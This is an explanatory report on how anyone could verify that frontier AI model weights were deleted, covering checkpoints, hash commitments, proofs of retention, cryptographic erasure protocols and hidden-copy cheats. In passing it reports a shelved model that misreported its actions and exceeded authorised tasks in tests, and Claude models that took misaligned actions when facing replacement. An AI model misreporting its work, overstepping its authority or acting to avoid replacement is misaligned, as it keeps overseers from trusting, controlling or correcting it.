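# Verifying the Deletion of Frontier AI Model Weights

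## Model weights, their copies, and what deletion can mean

Verifying the deletion of an AI model means confirming that its owner has destroyed every copy of it. The prover, a company or a state, claims to have deleted the model. The verifier, perhaps a rival state, a regulator or an international inspectorate, has to decide whether to believe the claim. The problem arises mainly in proposals for international limits on AI, under which a government might agree to give up a system it already has. It also arises on a smaller scale when a regulator orders a company to destroy a model. Verification is hard because the model is a computer file, and owners of valuable files usually keep several copies.

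### What the weights are

A modern AI model is a neural network, a very long series of multiplications and additions that turns an input, such as a question, into an output, such as an answer. The numbers it multiplies by are the weights. A training program, rather than an engineer, sets them. It feeds the network huge quantities of text and other data and, after each batch, shifts the weights slightly in the direction that would have improved the output. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) puts the number of weights in such systems at hundreds of billions to trillions. The model consists of the weights and the code that runs them. A competent team could write the code again, but the money spent on the training run went into producing the weights.

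All those numbers take up little storage space. *The Closing Window* (Barnett, 2026) puts the weights of the top open models, which anyone can download, at around one terabyte. That fits on a portable hard drive, and a ten-gigabit network link, which is ordinary in a data centre, can transfer it in under fifteen minutes. Companies that keep their weights private rarely publish the size of their models. Those models may well be larger, though probably not by enough to make them hard to store or copy.

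Barnett notes that producing the weights of a frontier model may take 10,000 or even 100,000 GPUs (the specialised chips that do the arithmetic), while the finished model runs on a single cluster of only a few. Outsiders have some hope of noticing training because of its scale, but running the model can be a small operation that is harder to notice.

### Why there are many copies from the start

A frontier model is too big for one chip, so developers spread each copy of the weights over a group of chips. Many such groups run in parallel, each training on a different part of the data, and they exchange updates to keep their copies synchronized. The system also periodically saves a checkpoint to storage, which contains the current weights and often the extra data needed to resume training from that point. Hardware fails regularly in runs of this size, and without checkpoints a team would have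 to start over, so a long run leaves many checkpoints in storage. A checkpoint from the last day of training is, for practical purposes, the model, so deleting only the final file leaves the model essentially intact.

Deploying a model creates more copies of its weights, even when the company has no wish to hide any. One running copy can serve only a limited number of people at once, so a popular service runs many, often in several data centres and sometimes on other companies' machines. Storage systems also make their own snapshots and backups.

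Inspection can also create copies. Scher and colleagues' draft treaty requires a state that carries out a monitored training run to give checkpoints, including the final trained model, to the treaty's technical body on request. If that body exercised this right, it would also hold the weights, and a later deletion would have to include any copies it stored.

### Encryption, keys and hashes

Proposals for proving deletion often use two tools from cryptography. The first, encryption, scrambles a file using a key, a secret number typically only 32 bytes long. Anyone with the key can unscramble the file, which is otherwise indistinguishable from noise. A terabyte of weights can therefore remain on a disk in full and still be useless, provided that nobody has the key and no unscrambled copy exists elsewhere.

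A hash is a short fingerprint of a file, computed with a public formula and usually 32 bytes long whatever the file's size. The same file always gives the same hash, changing a single bit gives a completely different one, and nobody knows a practical way to construct a second file that matches. A company could therefore publish the hash of its weights early on, keep the weights secret, and later show that the file it is destroying is the one it fingerprinted. This method, called a hash commitment, identifies the file but gives no information about how many copies exist. An owner can also change one weight in the last decimal place and get a model that behaves the same but has a different hash.

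### Why a state might have to prove a deletion

The draft treaty comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a Berkeley organisation that wants governments to stop the development of superintelligent AI. The plan works mainly through hardware because, as MIRI's *Summary* of the draft explains, software is much harder to monitor than nuclear weapons. It would ban new training runs above 10^24 FLOP (a FLOP is one elementary arithmetic operation) and gather nearly all AI chips into monitored facilities.

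Developers had already trained models above that cap. DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese open model, took about 3 × 10^24 FLOP to train, and Scher and colleagues count between 50 and 100 models above the cap as of mid-2025. The draft lets all of them keep running and forbids only further training of them above 10^23 FLOP. Many of these models have openly released weights, and the drafters accept that stopping people from using those is not feasible. They allow models that never left a company's servers because they judged that the systems of the time were not dangerous enough to need removing.

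The drafters' own precedents went further. To show that states have accepted limits below their current holdings, they cite the Washington Naval Treaty of 1922, which listed by name the warships its parties had to scrap, and the START treaty of 1991, under which the United States and the Soviet Union each had to phase out more than four thousand nuclear warheads. A similar AI agreement would list models by name and oblige their owners to destroy them. A government might want that if, before negotiations began, someone had already trained a model too dangerous to leave running. Like the naval powers, each party would then need a way to confirm that the others had complied.

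Barnett calls the verifiable deletion of weights "an unsolved problem" and thinks that a state might be unable to show its rivals that all copies were gone even when they were. An honest state would then lose the model without gaining any trust. He points out that weights are easy to copy and that ordinary training produces copies. Even if a developer kept tamper-proof logs of everything that happened to the weights during training, he argues, someone could still read the weights out of the hardware through a side channel, meaning physical traces such as a chip's power consumption. This would be much easier for the developer than for an outside thief, because the developer has the machines in its own building.

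This is an expert's judgement. Barnett does not prove that verification is impossible or test any method of doing it. The paper's main purpose is to persuade governments to act before anyone trains a dangerous model, and that case is stronger if deletion can accomplish less. He also wrote the treaty draft with three others, so the two documents should not count as independent opinions. Still, the facts about copying are not in dispute, and "unsolved" does not rule out partial solutions.

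If Barnett is right, the fallback is demanding. Once a dangerous model exists, he proposes that governments monitor what the developer's chips are running and watch for attempts to move the weights out, and he concedes that the weights may have left before the monitoring began. A hidden copy would need little hardware. The draft leaves clusters of up to 16 H100s, an Nvidia data-centre chip, outside the monitored facilities, partly because 16 of them would take about two years to complete a training run at the cap. But each H100 has 80 gigabytes of memory, so 16 of them hold roughly 1.3 terabytes, just enough to load a finished one-terabyte model within hours.

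### Withdrawn, shelved, restricted, deleted

News reports that a company has "pulled", "scrapped" or "shut down" a model can refer to several different acts. A developer can withdraw a released model by no longer serving it, shelve a model by deciding not to release it, or restrict access by continuing to run the model only for a chosen group of users. In all three cases it can keep the weights. Deletion means destroying the weights themselves, and two prominent cases from 2026 show how far a model can disappear from public view while its weights still exist.

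Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 on 9 June. Three days later the US government ordered it to suspend access for every foreign national, inside or outside the country. The order included Anthropic's own foreign employees, according to the company's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). A US official confirmed that the Commerce Department had sent the directive, according to Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026). Anthropic had no reliable way to check nationality in real time, so it cut off all users. The government lifted the controls on 30 June, and Fable 5 was available again the next day.

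A frontier model can't be retrained overnight, so Anthropic had plainly kept the weights throughout. The order concerned access, and nothing in Anthropic's account of it suggests that the government wanted the weights destroyed. Yet customers who sent a request to Fable 5 in the middle of June saw the same thing they would have seen if Anthropic had deleted every copy. A service's failure to respond is therefore evidence only that the model has been withdrawn.

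The same episode shows that a product name is a poor way to identify a model. Fable 5 and Mythos 5 share one underlying model, according to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026). Fable 5 went on general sale with strong safeguards, while Mythos 5, with fewer, went to a small number of trusted partners for defensive cybersecurity work. If Anthropic had been ordered to delete only Fable 5, it could have complied with the order's wording and still kept the weights. Fable 5 is also available through Amazon's, Google's and Microsoft's clouds, so a verifier would have to find out whose machines hold the weights.

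On 28 September, OpenAI said it had shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to launch in October. *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns* (Rai, 2026) reports that in internal tests the model had sometimes misreported its actions and gone beyond the tasks it was authorised to perform. Engadget's *OpenAI reportedly cancels GPT-6.1 Astra's release over deceptive behavior* describes the model as scrapped, but also reports that OpenAI will use its base model for future generations of GPT-6. A base model is the network after the first and longest phase of training, before the further training that shapes its behaviour. Digital Trends' *OpenAI cancels its next AI model because it couldn’t be trusted* says only that OpenAI hopes to reuse it. Both articles draw on the same *Wall Street Journal* report, so they count as one source. In either account, OpenAI cancelled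 the release but intended to keep most of what the training had produced.

### Four claims that "deleted" can stand for

A prover who says that the weights themselves are gone may mean any of four things, listed below from weakest to strongest. In this report, each claim includes all the weaker ones.

1. This device is erased.
2. Every declared copy is erased.
3. No undeclared copy exists.
4. Nothing equivalent to the model survives.

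Erasing a single device is a physics and engineering problem. The verifier can in principle stand next to the machine or disk, and has to determine whether the weights remain anywhere in its memory.

To claim that every declared copy is erased, the prover needs to declare an inventory of every copy and where it is held, including training clusters, checkpoints, serving replicas, backups and anything held by cloud partners. The verifier then repeats the single-device check for each entry. This may be slow and costly, and third parties may own some of the storage, but the verifier can finish because the list is finite.

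The claim that no undeclared copy exists is a claim that the inventory is complete. A prover can make it in good faith and still be wrong, because it may have forgotten a copy, or an employee or a thief may have made one without its knowledge. Erasing the declared copies, however thoroughly, does not show that no others exist. Even one hidden copy preserves the whole model and can be used to make a thousand more within a day, whereas a state that hides one warhead out of four thousand keeps only a tiny part of its arsenal.

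Even if the inventory was complete and every copy on it is gone, the prover may still have a model that does the same work. It could have compressed the weights, trained them a little further, or used the model's outputs to train a second model. Comparing hashes would not reveal the resulting model in any of these cases, because its file differs from the original. The verifier has to compare what the models can do, and the two sides have to agree beforehand on how similar two models can be before they count as the same. Barnett's definition of a dangerous model includes any system that someone could modify into a harmful one. By that standard, a retained base model, such as the one GPT-6.1 Astra was built on, could count as a surviving dangerous model even though it is not the model the developer deleted.

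Equivalence here covers only models that already exist. It excludes the training data, code and know-how that the prover could use to build the model again, because otherwise no one who had once built a frontier model could truthfully claim to have deleted it. Rebuilding the model would take another training run on thousands of chips, which a cap on training is meant to address.

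## Why keeping a file can be proved and not having it cannot

A developer can prove to an outsider that it still has a model's weights, using cryptography that is well understood and takes little computation. Such proofs work because someone who holds a file can do things that nobody without it can do. The developer has no matching way to prove that the weights are gone, because someone who holds a file can always act as though it did not exist.

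### How a holder proves possession

The simplest test uses a hash. The verifier sends a random number to the holder, who puts it in front of the file, hashes the two together and returns the 32-byte result. The number has to be new each time, because otherwise the holder could save the old answer and delete the file. It also has to go in front, because common hash functions process a file from beginning to end. If the number came last, the holder could process the file once, save a short intermediate result, and answer every later challenge without the file.

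The verifier has to know the right answer, preferably without storing the file. Juels and Kaliski (2007), in *PORs* (short for "proofs of retrievability"), describe a version in which the verifier computes a batch of answers while it still has access to the file, then uses up one per check. They object that the verifier must store an answer for every future check and that the holder must read the whole file every time. Reading the whole file is manageable for a single model, since a terabyte takes about seventeen minutes at one gigabyte per second, but it would be a heavy burden for a large archive.

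Their own scheme replaces the full reading with spot checks. Before storage, the verifier encrypts the file and hides random check blocks in it that look like any other block. Later it asks for the check blocks at a few positions. A holder that has lost a fifth of the file has about a one in five chance of missing any given check block, so its chance of returning a hundred correctly is roughly one in five billion. Spot checks would probably miss the loss of a few bits, so the scheme also adds error-correcting data that lets the verifier repair small losses. The scheme in *Provable Data Possession at Untrusted Stores* (Ateniese, Burns and colleagues, 2007) also samples random blocks, and its verifier keeps the same small amount of data whatever the file's size.

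Cryptographers say such a test proves possession if the whole file could be rebuilt from any prover that passes reliably. The procedure for rebuilding it, called an "extractor", questions the prover repeatedly and reconstructs the file from the answers. Passing doesn't show how many copies there are, because a prover with ten copies gives the same answers as a prover with one. Failing shows very little, since a prover can have the file and decline to answer. Juels and Kaliski note that even a prover that has just passed can refuse to hand the file over.

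### Proof of retention and the promise to keep weights

A 2026 proposal would apply these methods to retired AI models under the name "proof of retention". When retiring a model, a developer would register a fingerprint of the weights, then publish a short proof at regular intervals that it still holds a matching file. Anyone could check the proof without the weights leaving the developer's storage, so checking would create no new copies.

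The weak point is registration, because a developer could register a file of zeros and keep it for decades. The proposal therefore needs an outside auditor to confirm at the start that the fingerprint belongs to a working model, preferably the one customers used. The auditor could test this by running the archived weights on old prompts and comparing the results with recorded responses. Deletion has the same weak point, because a verifier who watches a developer destroy a file also needs to know that the file was the model.

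In *Commitments on model deprecation and preservation* (2025), Anthropic promises to preserve the weights of every model it has released publicly, and of every model in significant internal use from then on, for at least as long as the company exists. It gives as reasons that some users value particular models, that researchers can still learn from old ones, and that some Claude models in tests took misaligned actions when they faced replacement and had no other recourse. The reason it considers most speculative is that models might have morally relevant preferences about being replaced.

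Anthropic's *An update on our model deprecation commitments for Claude Opus 3* describes the first full retirement under this policy. The company retired Opus 3 on 5 January 2026 but kept it available to paying subscribers, and to developers on request, so a "retired" model may still be running.

These commitments conflict with deletion. Anthropic's constitution for Claude, which describes the character the company wants its models to have, makes an exception for extreme cases such as a legal duty to delete, so a court or a treaty could still require deletion without forcing the company to break its word. But Anthropic also undertakes to look for a way to preserve the weights if it ceases to exist. An archive built to outlast its owner would probably need copies in several places, perhaps held by other organisations, and a verifier would have to find all of them. The verifier would also face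 a company that has given public reasons for wanting to keep its models. However, a well-run archive has good records, which would be a useful start on a declared inventory.

Suppose a developer had published proofs of retention for years, then announced that it had deleted the model and stopped publishing them. The announcement might be true, but the developer might equally have kept the file and only stopped publishing the proofs.

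### Why no such proof exists for absence

Imagine two developers who have each agreed to delete a model. The honest one erases every copy. The dishonest one first copies the weights to a portable drive and locks it in a cupboard that the verifier knows nothing about, and then does exactly what the honest one does, with the same erasures, the same paperwork and the same answers to questions. Call the full record of what the verifier sees the transcript. The argument then has four steps:

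1. Anyone with access to digital data can copy it perfectly and leave the original unchanged.
2. A prover with one hidden copy can behave everywhere else exactly as an honest prover would.
3. The verifier therefore sees the same transcript in both cases.
4. No test based on the transcript can tell the two provers apart.

If a test passes an honest developer with probability *p*, it also passes a developer hiding a copy with probability *p*. A verifier using such a test to catch 90% of developers hiding a copy would also fail 90% of honest ones. Asking more questions, or choosing them at random, does not help, because both kinds of developer give the same answers.

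Cryptographers treat the conclusion as settled. *Proving Erasure* (Coiteux-Roy and Wolf, 2019) explains that a server can't prove it kept no secret backup because nobody can detect the act of copying. *Cryptography with Certified Deletion* (Bartusek and Khurana, 2022) concludes that cryptography therefore can't enforce European and Californian rules on data deletion against a company that intends to cheat. *Constant-Rate Certified Deletion* (Chung, Huang and colleagues, 2026) still starts from the same impossibility. All three papers use it to motivate work on quantum methods. They state it in a few lines without a formal proof, but the argument is short enough for a reader to check step by step.

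*Quantum encryption with certified deletion* (Broadbent and Islam, 2019) compares an encrypted file to a locked safe. If Bob has Alice's safe but has never had the key, he can prove that he has given up the contents by returning the safe. But returning an encrypted file proves nothing, because any copy he kept will work just as well once he gets the key. Copying often leaves traces, such as an entry in an access log or a terabyte of unexplained network traffic, but those traces are on machines that belong to the prover.

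The second step, which concerns what a prover *can* do, is the most open to doubt. A drive in a cupboard uses no electricity and needs no staff, so keeping a copy need not change anything the verifier sees. But real provers make mistakes, and the person who put the drive there may talk. A state that wants to use the copy also has to load it onto chips, and its rivals may notice its new capabilities. The argument covers a careful cheat who leaves the copy unused, which is a serious case because a government might keep a dangerous model purely as insurance.

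The third step depends on where the verifier can look. An inspector with the right to open every cupboard in the country would see a different transcript if one of them contained the drive. But no state is likely to grant that right, and searching a whole country for something that fits in a coat pocket would be hopeless. The step holds if the verifier can see only the places and records that the prover chooses to open.

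If the first three steps hold, so does the fourth, and it applies even to methods that look much more rigorous than a signed promise, such as a complete log of every copy ever made with a matching deletion for each. A dishonest developer can keep one copy, leave it out of the log, and present a log that looks just as complete. The log helps only if the developer could not copy the weights without creating an entry, and in that case the evidence comes from the restriction on the developer.

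### What would have to bound the prover

To escape the conclusion, something has to stop the prover from making a copy, storing it or reading it. There are five main candidates:

- **Limited memory.** If the verifier knows exactly how much a device can store, it can have the prover fill all of it with random data, which leaves no room for the weights.
- **Isolation from helpers.** If the device cannot communicate during the test, it cannot send the weights elsewhere or have another machine answer for it.
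- **Sealed hardware.** If the weights have only ever existed inside tamper-resistant machines that will not export them, the prover has had no opportunity to make an outside copy.
- **A key that never left one place.** If every copy is encrypted and the only key has always stayed inside one device, destroying the key makes all the copies unreadable together.
- **Quantum states.** Nobody can copy an unknown quantum state, so a prover that received data only in that form could show that it had given the data up.

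The first two work as a pair and apply to a single device. *Quantum Proofs of Deletion for Learning with Errors* (2022) therefore says that proofs of secure erasure, the name for memory-filling tests, achieve only a limited kind of deletion. Even if every machine in a data centre passed perfectly, the verifier would learn nothing about a drive that was never in the building.

Sealed hardware, a confined key and quantum encoding could in principle cover every copy, but each has to be in place before the prover first holds the weights in usable form, because none of them affects copies made earlier. Existing frontier models were trained on ordinary hardware that their developers control, so it is too late to use these methods for them. For a future model, the developer would have to accept the restrictions before training began, presumably before anyone knew whether the model would be dangerous.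 Even then, the side-channel extraction that Barnett warns of would remain a risk.

Encryption also leaves the encrypted copies in existence, and Chung and colleagues point out that someone may later leak the key or break the cipher. A verifier who relies on a destroyed key therefore also relies on the cipher remaining unbroken for as long as the model would be worth recovering.

Researchers have also formally defined what a company must do to count as having deleted someone's data, assuming that the company is honest and follows the procedure. *Quantum Proofs of Deletion for Learning with Errors* criticises the scope of this work as narrow. Such a definition can help an honest company find out that its procedure misses a backup, but it doesn't protect a suspicious rival against a company that lies.

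### Whether proof is too high a standard

It may seem unfair to ask an AI developer for stronger proof than courts or arms inspectors require. Courts convict people on evidence that leaves some doubt, and arms inspectors report on countries they have not searched completely. States have also accepted intrusive checks when they thought the stakes were high enough. Barnett notes that the START treaties let each superpower monitor the other's nuclear sites despite deep mutual distrust.

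The objection is right about the standard. A verifier should ask how likely it is that a hidden copy remains, and can have good reasons to think this unlikely without being able to rule it out. The indistinguishability argument still limits what those reasons can be. Evidence that a careful cheat could produce as easily as an honest developer should not change the verifier's estimate. A certificate of destruction signed by the developer should change it very little. A cloud company's billing records are better evidence, because a cheat would have to get another firm to falsify them. Private interviews with engineers are also better, because a cheat would have to be sure that every engineer would hide the truth. How much such evidence adds depends on how much more likely it would be if no copy remained than if one did, which a verifier can estimate at least roughly.

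Proofs of possession can be used to disprove a claim of deletion. Before the developer erases the model, the verifier could compute a set of challenges and answers on the developer's premises and keep them secret. An engineer who later found a surviving copy could answer a challenge and show that the claim was false, without smuggling out a terabyte of weights. Slightly altering the hidden copy would defeat this check, and the engineer would then have to show the verifier the model running. If many people had a safe way to come forward and none did so for years, that would be some evidence that no copy remained, but it would be weak evidence if only two people would have known about a copy.

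The acceptable probability that a copy survives depends on what that copy could do. A regulator that orders a company to destroy a model built on unlawfully collected photographs might accept a one-in-ten chance, since the harm would be limited and the company could face penalties if it used the copy. For a model that governments consider dangerous enough to ban by treaty, one in ten could be far too high. Barnett is writing about the second kind of case, and acknowledges that his proposed measures matter less to governments willing to accept considerably lower assurance, which he equates with accepting less safety. The parties to a treaty would have to agree on an acceptable level of doubt before any of them deleted a model, because a party that had already given up its own would have strong reason to demand more certainty from the others.

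## Proving that a single device has been erased

The claim that one device is erased is the weakest of the four, and the one engineers have studied most. Owners routinely wipe drives before selling or scrapping them, and there is official guidance on how to do it. That guidance protects an honest owner against strangers who later get hold of the drive, but a verifier can't assume the owner is honest. The closest existing tests come from work on removing hostile software from a device that can't be trusted to report its own state.

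### Clear, purge and destroy

The main American reference is Special Publication 800-88, *Guidelines for Media Sanitization* (Chandramouli and Hibbard, 2025), from NIST, the national standards institute. The current revision, which replaced a 2014 edition, defines sanitization as a process that makes access to the data on a storage medium "infeasible for a given level of effort".

Blancco and BitRaser, two vendors of erasure software, summarise the standard's three methods. Clearing uses software, usually to overwrite the data, so that nobody can read it through the drive's normal connection. Purging prevents recovery even in a well-equipped laboratory but leaves the drive potentially usable. Destroying, for example by shredding, also prevents laboratory recovery and leaves the drive permanently unable to store data. Clearing is too weak for a deletion agreement, because the party most likely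 to attempt recovery is the owner, who keeps the drive and has unlimited time to work on it.

NIST (2025) now refers readers to other standards, such as IEEE 2883, for the technical details of every method except destroying an encryption key. In a July 2025 draft of the revision, Chandramouli and Hibbard assume that an organisation already knows where all its information is, which a verifier does not yet know, and they treat finding that information as outside their scope.

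### Why overwriting can miss part of a solid-state drive

A hard drive writes new data over the old in the same physical place, so overwriting the whole disk normally removes everything. A solid-state drive stores data in flash pages, grouped into blocks of typically 64 to 256 pages, and can erase only whole blocks. When a computer overwrites a file, a controller inside the drive writes the new version to empty pages and records the new location. The old version stays in place until the controller erases the blocks that hold it, but the computer can no longer read it.

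In *Reliably Erasing Data From Flash-Based Solid State Drives* (2011), Wei, Grupp and colleagues measured how much data survives erasure. They wrote a recognisable pattern to each drive, applied an erasure method, took the drive apart and read the chips directly with equipment that cost about $1,000 to build. The drives contained 6% to 25% more flash than their advertised capacity. After the team saved 1,000 small files on one drive, its chips held up to 16 old copies of some files.

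Eight of the twelve drives reported supporting a built-in command that erases everything. One of the eight encrypted its contents, so the team could not check the result. Four of the others erased reliably. Two erased their data only if their firmware had recently been reset, and otherwise reported that the command had failed. The last reported success but left all its data in place.

Overwriting a whole drive twice usually worked, but one drive still held about 1% of its data, roughly a gigabyte, after twenty passes. Every method for erasing a single file failed, and in the worst runs about three quarters of the file survived. Degaussing, which wipes hard drives with a strong magnetic field, left the data on flash chips intact.

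Those drives are fifteen years old, so their failure rates are weak evidence about drives sold today, though modern drives still keep spare flash that the computer can't address. Leaking one per cent of a customer database would be serious, but the same fraction of a model's weights, scattered over several chips, is probably useless because a network needs nearly all its numbers to work. However, the drive that reported success without erasing anything would have kept the entire model.

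Wei and colleagues conclude that drives need erase commands whose results someone can verify. They describe one design, SAFE ("Scramble and Finally Erase"), which also appears in Wei and Swanson's later talk, *Challenges in Reliably Sanitizing Solid State Disks* (2012). A SAFE drive destroys its encryption key, erases every block, and then stays in a state that lets an inspector dismantle it and confirm that the blocks are empty. Dismantling ruins the drive, so an inspector would presumably check only a random sample of drives.

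### Filling the memory

A proof of secure erasure, the memory-filling test mentioned earlier, does not rely on the device's own erase command. In this literature, the prover is the device, not its owner. *Secure Memory Erasure in the Presence of Man-in-the-Middle Attackers* (Trujillo-Rasua, 2019) requires the prover and verifier to hold the same value in memory at some step of the protocol, and this value must be as large as all of the prover's writable memory.

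The simplest version has three steps:

1. The verifier generates random data exactly as long as the device's memory.
2. It sends the data, and the device has to store it on top of whatever was there.
3. Once everything has arrived, the verifier asks for the data back and compares.

The data has to be random because a device could compress anything with a pattern and use the space it saved to keep weights. The verifier also has to wait until the transfer ends before asking for the data back, or the device could return each piece as it arrived and store nothing.

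Perito and Tsudik, who introduced these proofs in 2010, replaced the long reply with a short one. *Empirical Evaluation of Memory-Erasure Protocols* (Gil-Pons, Mauw and Trujillo-Rasua, 2025) explains that the device returns a keyed hash of the data, called an HMAC, using the last few bits the verifier sent as the key. The calculation begins with the key, so the device can't start until the last bits arrive and has to store everything else until then. Perito and Tsudik argued for the protocol's security informally, without specifying what properties the HMAC must have. Karame and Li later proposed a more efficient variant, also without a formal proof.

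The verifier still has to send a message as long as the memory, which is slow over a weak radio link. It could instead send a short seed and have the device expand it into random-looking data, but then the device could keep only the seed and recompute any part of the data on request. Dziembowski, Kazana and Wichs dealt with this in 2011 by making the recomputation slow.

The method uses a labelling function on a network of points joined by arrows. Each point's label is the hash of the point's number together with the labels of all the points whose arrows lead to it. The device computes labels until they fill its memory, and the verifier then asks for some of them and expects quick answers. A device that stored the labels can answer at once. If it discarded some, it has to recompute them from earlier labels, which it may also have discarded.

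The security proof models this as a pebble game. A pebble on a point represents a stored label, and a player can place a pebble on a point only if every point leading to it already has one. The number of pebbles represents memory, and the number of moves represents time. If no player can reach the requested points quickly with few pebbles, no device can answer quickly with too little memory.

The method's computing time grows with the square of the memory size, so doubling the memory quadruples the time. In 2014, Karvelas and Kiayias reduced this so that the time grows only slightly faster than the memory size, but their proof guarantees the erasure of only 1/32 of the memory.

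### Keeping helpers out

The early protocols assume that the device is isolated from any machine that could answer for it. Perito and Tsudik enforced this by jamming the radio signals of every other device nearby. Trujillo-Rasua objects that jamming is not fully effective and may be illegal on some frequencies. He proposes assuming only that any such machine is farther away than some minimum distance, and using signal travel time to exclude it. He proves that, under standard assumptions, a working protocol exists if and only if that minimum distance is greater than zero.

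Bursuc, Mauw and colleagues (2024), in *Software-Based Memory Erasure with relaxed isolation requirements*, developed this idea into three protocols with explicit limits on the chance of cheating. They also found that Trujillo-Rasua's own protocol let a device discard the parts of the filling that later questions could no longer reach. In the new protocols, the helper can have unlimited memory and computing power. It can communicate with the device before the test and between questions, and can rewrite the device's memory after each question. The only thing it can't do is receive a question and return the answer within the time limit.

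In the simplest of the three protocols, the verifier fills the device's memory with random data and then requests one randomly chosen block at a time, timing each response. The device passes if every response is correct and on time. A device that has kept a fraction *f* of its memory for something else can answer about 1 − *f* of the possible requests, so it passes *r* rounds with a probability of about (1 − *f*)^*r*.

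The proven bound is slightly weaker, because a device might store its answers more cleverly than block by block. For a memory of *m* blocks of *w* bits each, of which the device keeps back *y* bits, the probability of passing is at most

(1 − ⌈(*y* − *m* − *w* + 1)/*w*⌉/*m*)^*r* + *m*(*m* + 1)/2^*w*

provided that *y* is at least *m* + *w*. (The half-brackets mean rounding up.) With blocks of a few kilobytes, the result is almost the same as the simple formula.

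The other two protocols replace the long message with labels on a new kind of network, which the device can label with almost no spare memory. For a device with 100 kilobytes of memory, Bursuc and colleagues calculate that it takes 112 rounds to reduce the chance of missing 6 kilobytes of malware to one in a thousand. They assume that a cheating device never guesses, and the bound is looser without that assumption.

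### What the 2025 comparison measured

Gil-Pons and colleagues programmed seven protocols on three Texas Instruments microcontrollers, the small processors found in sensors and appliances. A laptop about one metre away acted as the verifier, connected over Bluetooth. The team tried six hash-function implementations and erased 2 kilobytes on the two slower chips and up to 8 kilobytes on the fastest. The table gives total times in seconds with the best hash function for each case. The three protocols by Bursuc and colleagues used 71 timed rounds, enough to guarantee the erasure of 90% of the memory with at most a one in a thousand chance that a cheating device passes.

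| Protocol | Memory erased | F5529, 2 KB | FR5994, 2 KB | CC2652, 8 KB |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perito and Tsudik | all, no formal proof | 2.9 | 2.4 | 23.2 |
| Karame and Li | all, no formal proof | 2.9 | 2.4 | 23.3 |
| Dziembowski, Kazana and Wichs | all | 10.0 | 3.2 | 1.9 |
| Karvelas and Kiayias | 1/32 | 16.7 | 5.1 | 1.3 |
| Bursuc and colleagues, random data | 90% | 6.8 | 6.8 | 29.7 |
| Bursuc and colleagues, labels | 90% | 31.1 | 13.3 | 8.7 |
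| Bursuc and colleagues, light version of labels | 90% | 18.3 | 9.3 | 7.2 |

No protocol was fastest in every case. The quadratic method of Dziembowski, Kazana and Wichs did surprisingly well, because the squared term hardly matters with so little memory. The choice of hash function made a large difference, and the slowest combination of protocol and hash function took 223 seconds to erase 2 kilobytes.

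These timings measure speed, and the team says its implementations serve only to test performance. Each one erased a fixed array rather than the device's whole memory. The timings also don't show that a time limit would prevent a device from using a remote helper. On the fastest chip, the light version took about 6.6 seconds for its 71 rounds, or about 93 milliseconds per round. In that time, a signal moving at the speed of light could reach a helper almost 14,000 kilometres away and return. A time limit loose enough for this Bluetooth link would therefore exclude almost no helpers, so a real test would need much faster exchanges.

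### An illustrative server

In a hypothetical example much larger than those experiments, an AI server has 1.5 terabytes of memory on its AI chips, 2 terabytes of ordinary working memory and 30 terabytes on solid-state drives, for a total of 33.5 terabytes. The verifier unplugs every network cable and connects its own, which carries 100 gigabits (12.5 gigabytes) per second. Filling the server with random data at that speed takes about 45 minutes, provided that its drives can write that fast. If the verifier generates the data from a secret key, it can regenerate any block it wants to check and doesn't need to store a copy.

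Suppose the server keeps one terabyte of weights. It then has room for only 32.5 terabytes of the filling, so about 3% is missing. A random check has a 97% chance of landing on a block that the server stored, and the chance that 200 checks all do so is 0.97015^200, or about 0.2%. About 230 checks would bring this chance below 0.1%.

The weights' large size makes them easier to find by random checks, which would almost never detect a few kilobytes of malware on the same server. But a developer could keep a smaller version of the model, and 200 checks would miss a 250-gigabyte version about 22% of the time.

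The choice of protocol also matters more at this scale. If the time for the quadratic method grew as expected from the 8-kilobyte measurement, the same microcontroller would take about a trillion years to fill 33.5 terabytes, and a machine a billion times faster would take about a thousand years. The method of Karvelas and Kiayias would guarantee the erasure of only about one terabyte, leaving enough room for thirty copies of the model. For a large memory on a fast network, Gil-Pons and colleagues recommend sending random data and timing the checks, as in this example.

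The calculation assumes that the verifier knows how much the server can store. If its drives had the same proportion of hidden flash as those Wei and colleagues dismantled, 30 terabytes of advertised storage would come with another 1.8 to 7.5 terabytes that filling the drives normally might not reach. The standard controller would not let the server use that space freely, but an owner who could rewrite the controller's software might hide the whole model there. Bursuc and colleagues distinguish their protocols from tools that prevent data from being recovered by advanced forensics.

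### How a helper or one extra drive defeats the check

The server can pass this test without erasing the weights if it has a connection that the verifier has missed, such as a small radio or a second cable. As the filling arrives, the server sends one terabyte of it to a helper machine and keeps the weights in the space that terabyte would have filled. When the verifier asks for a missing block, the server fetches it from the helper, so it answers all 200 questions correctly.

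A time limit might expose the delay, but it has to be loose enough for an honest server to pass. A solid-state drive takes about a tenth of a millisecond to return a block, long enough for light to travel 15 kilometres and back. A helper in the next rack that holds the missing blocks in fast working memory could therefore answer as quickly as the server's own drive. The verifier would have to isolate the server by unplugging its cables and putting it in a shielded room, which is easier than isolating a wireless sensor.

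Hiding a copy of the weights on an undeclared drive, like the one in the cupboard earlier, is an even simpler way to cheat. The server stores all 33.5 terabytes of random data, so it passes however many checks the verifier runs, and the developer copies the weights back after the verifier leaves.

The proof is valid here, because the server was erased. The protocols were designed to remove malware, and someone cleaning an infected sensor doesn't mind that copies of the malware exist elsewhere.

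### What a data centre would add

If the verifier tests a thousand such servers one after another, the developer can move the weights from a server awaiting its test to one that has already passed. The verifier therefore has to fill all of them and keep them full until it has checked the last. Doing this over a single 100-gigabit link would take about 31 days, during which the servers could do no other work. Giving each server its own link would cut the time to 45 minutes, but the verifier would then have to supply 100 terabits of random data per second.

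The developer could also hide one gigabyte of the weights on each server. With 200 checks on every machine, the developer would still have only about a 0.3% chance of passing all 200,000, so spreading out the weights doesn't help if a single wrong answer counts as failure. But the verifier would see only about six wrong answers on average, on different machines, and the developer could blame faulty hardware. The two sides would need to agree in advance how many errors to tolerate and how to investigate them.

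Filling the servers also destroys everything else on them. The developer first has to copy off site any customer data or unrelated research that it is entitled to keep, then restore it afterwards. If those files are encrypted, the verifier can't tell them from encrypted weights. It could insist on inspecting them unencrypted, but the developer's customers might reasonably refuse.

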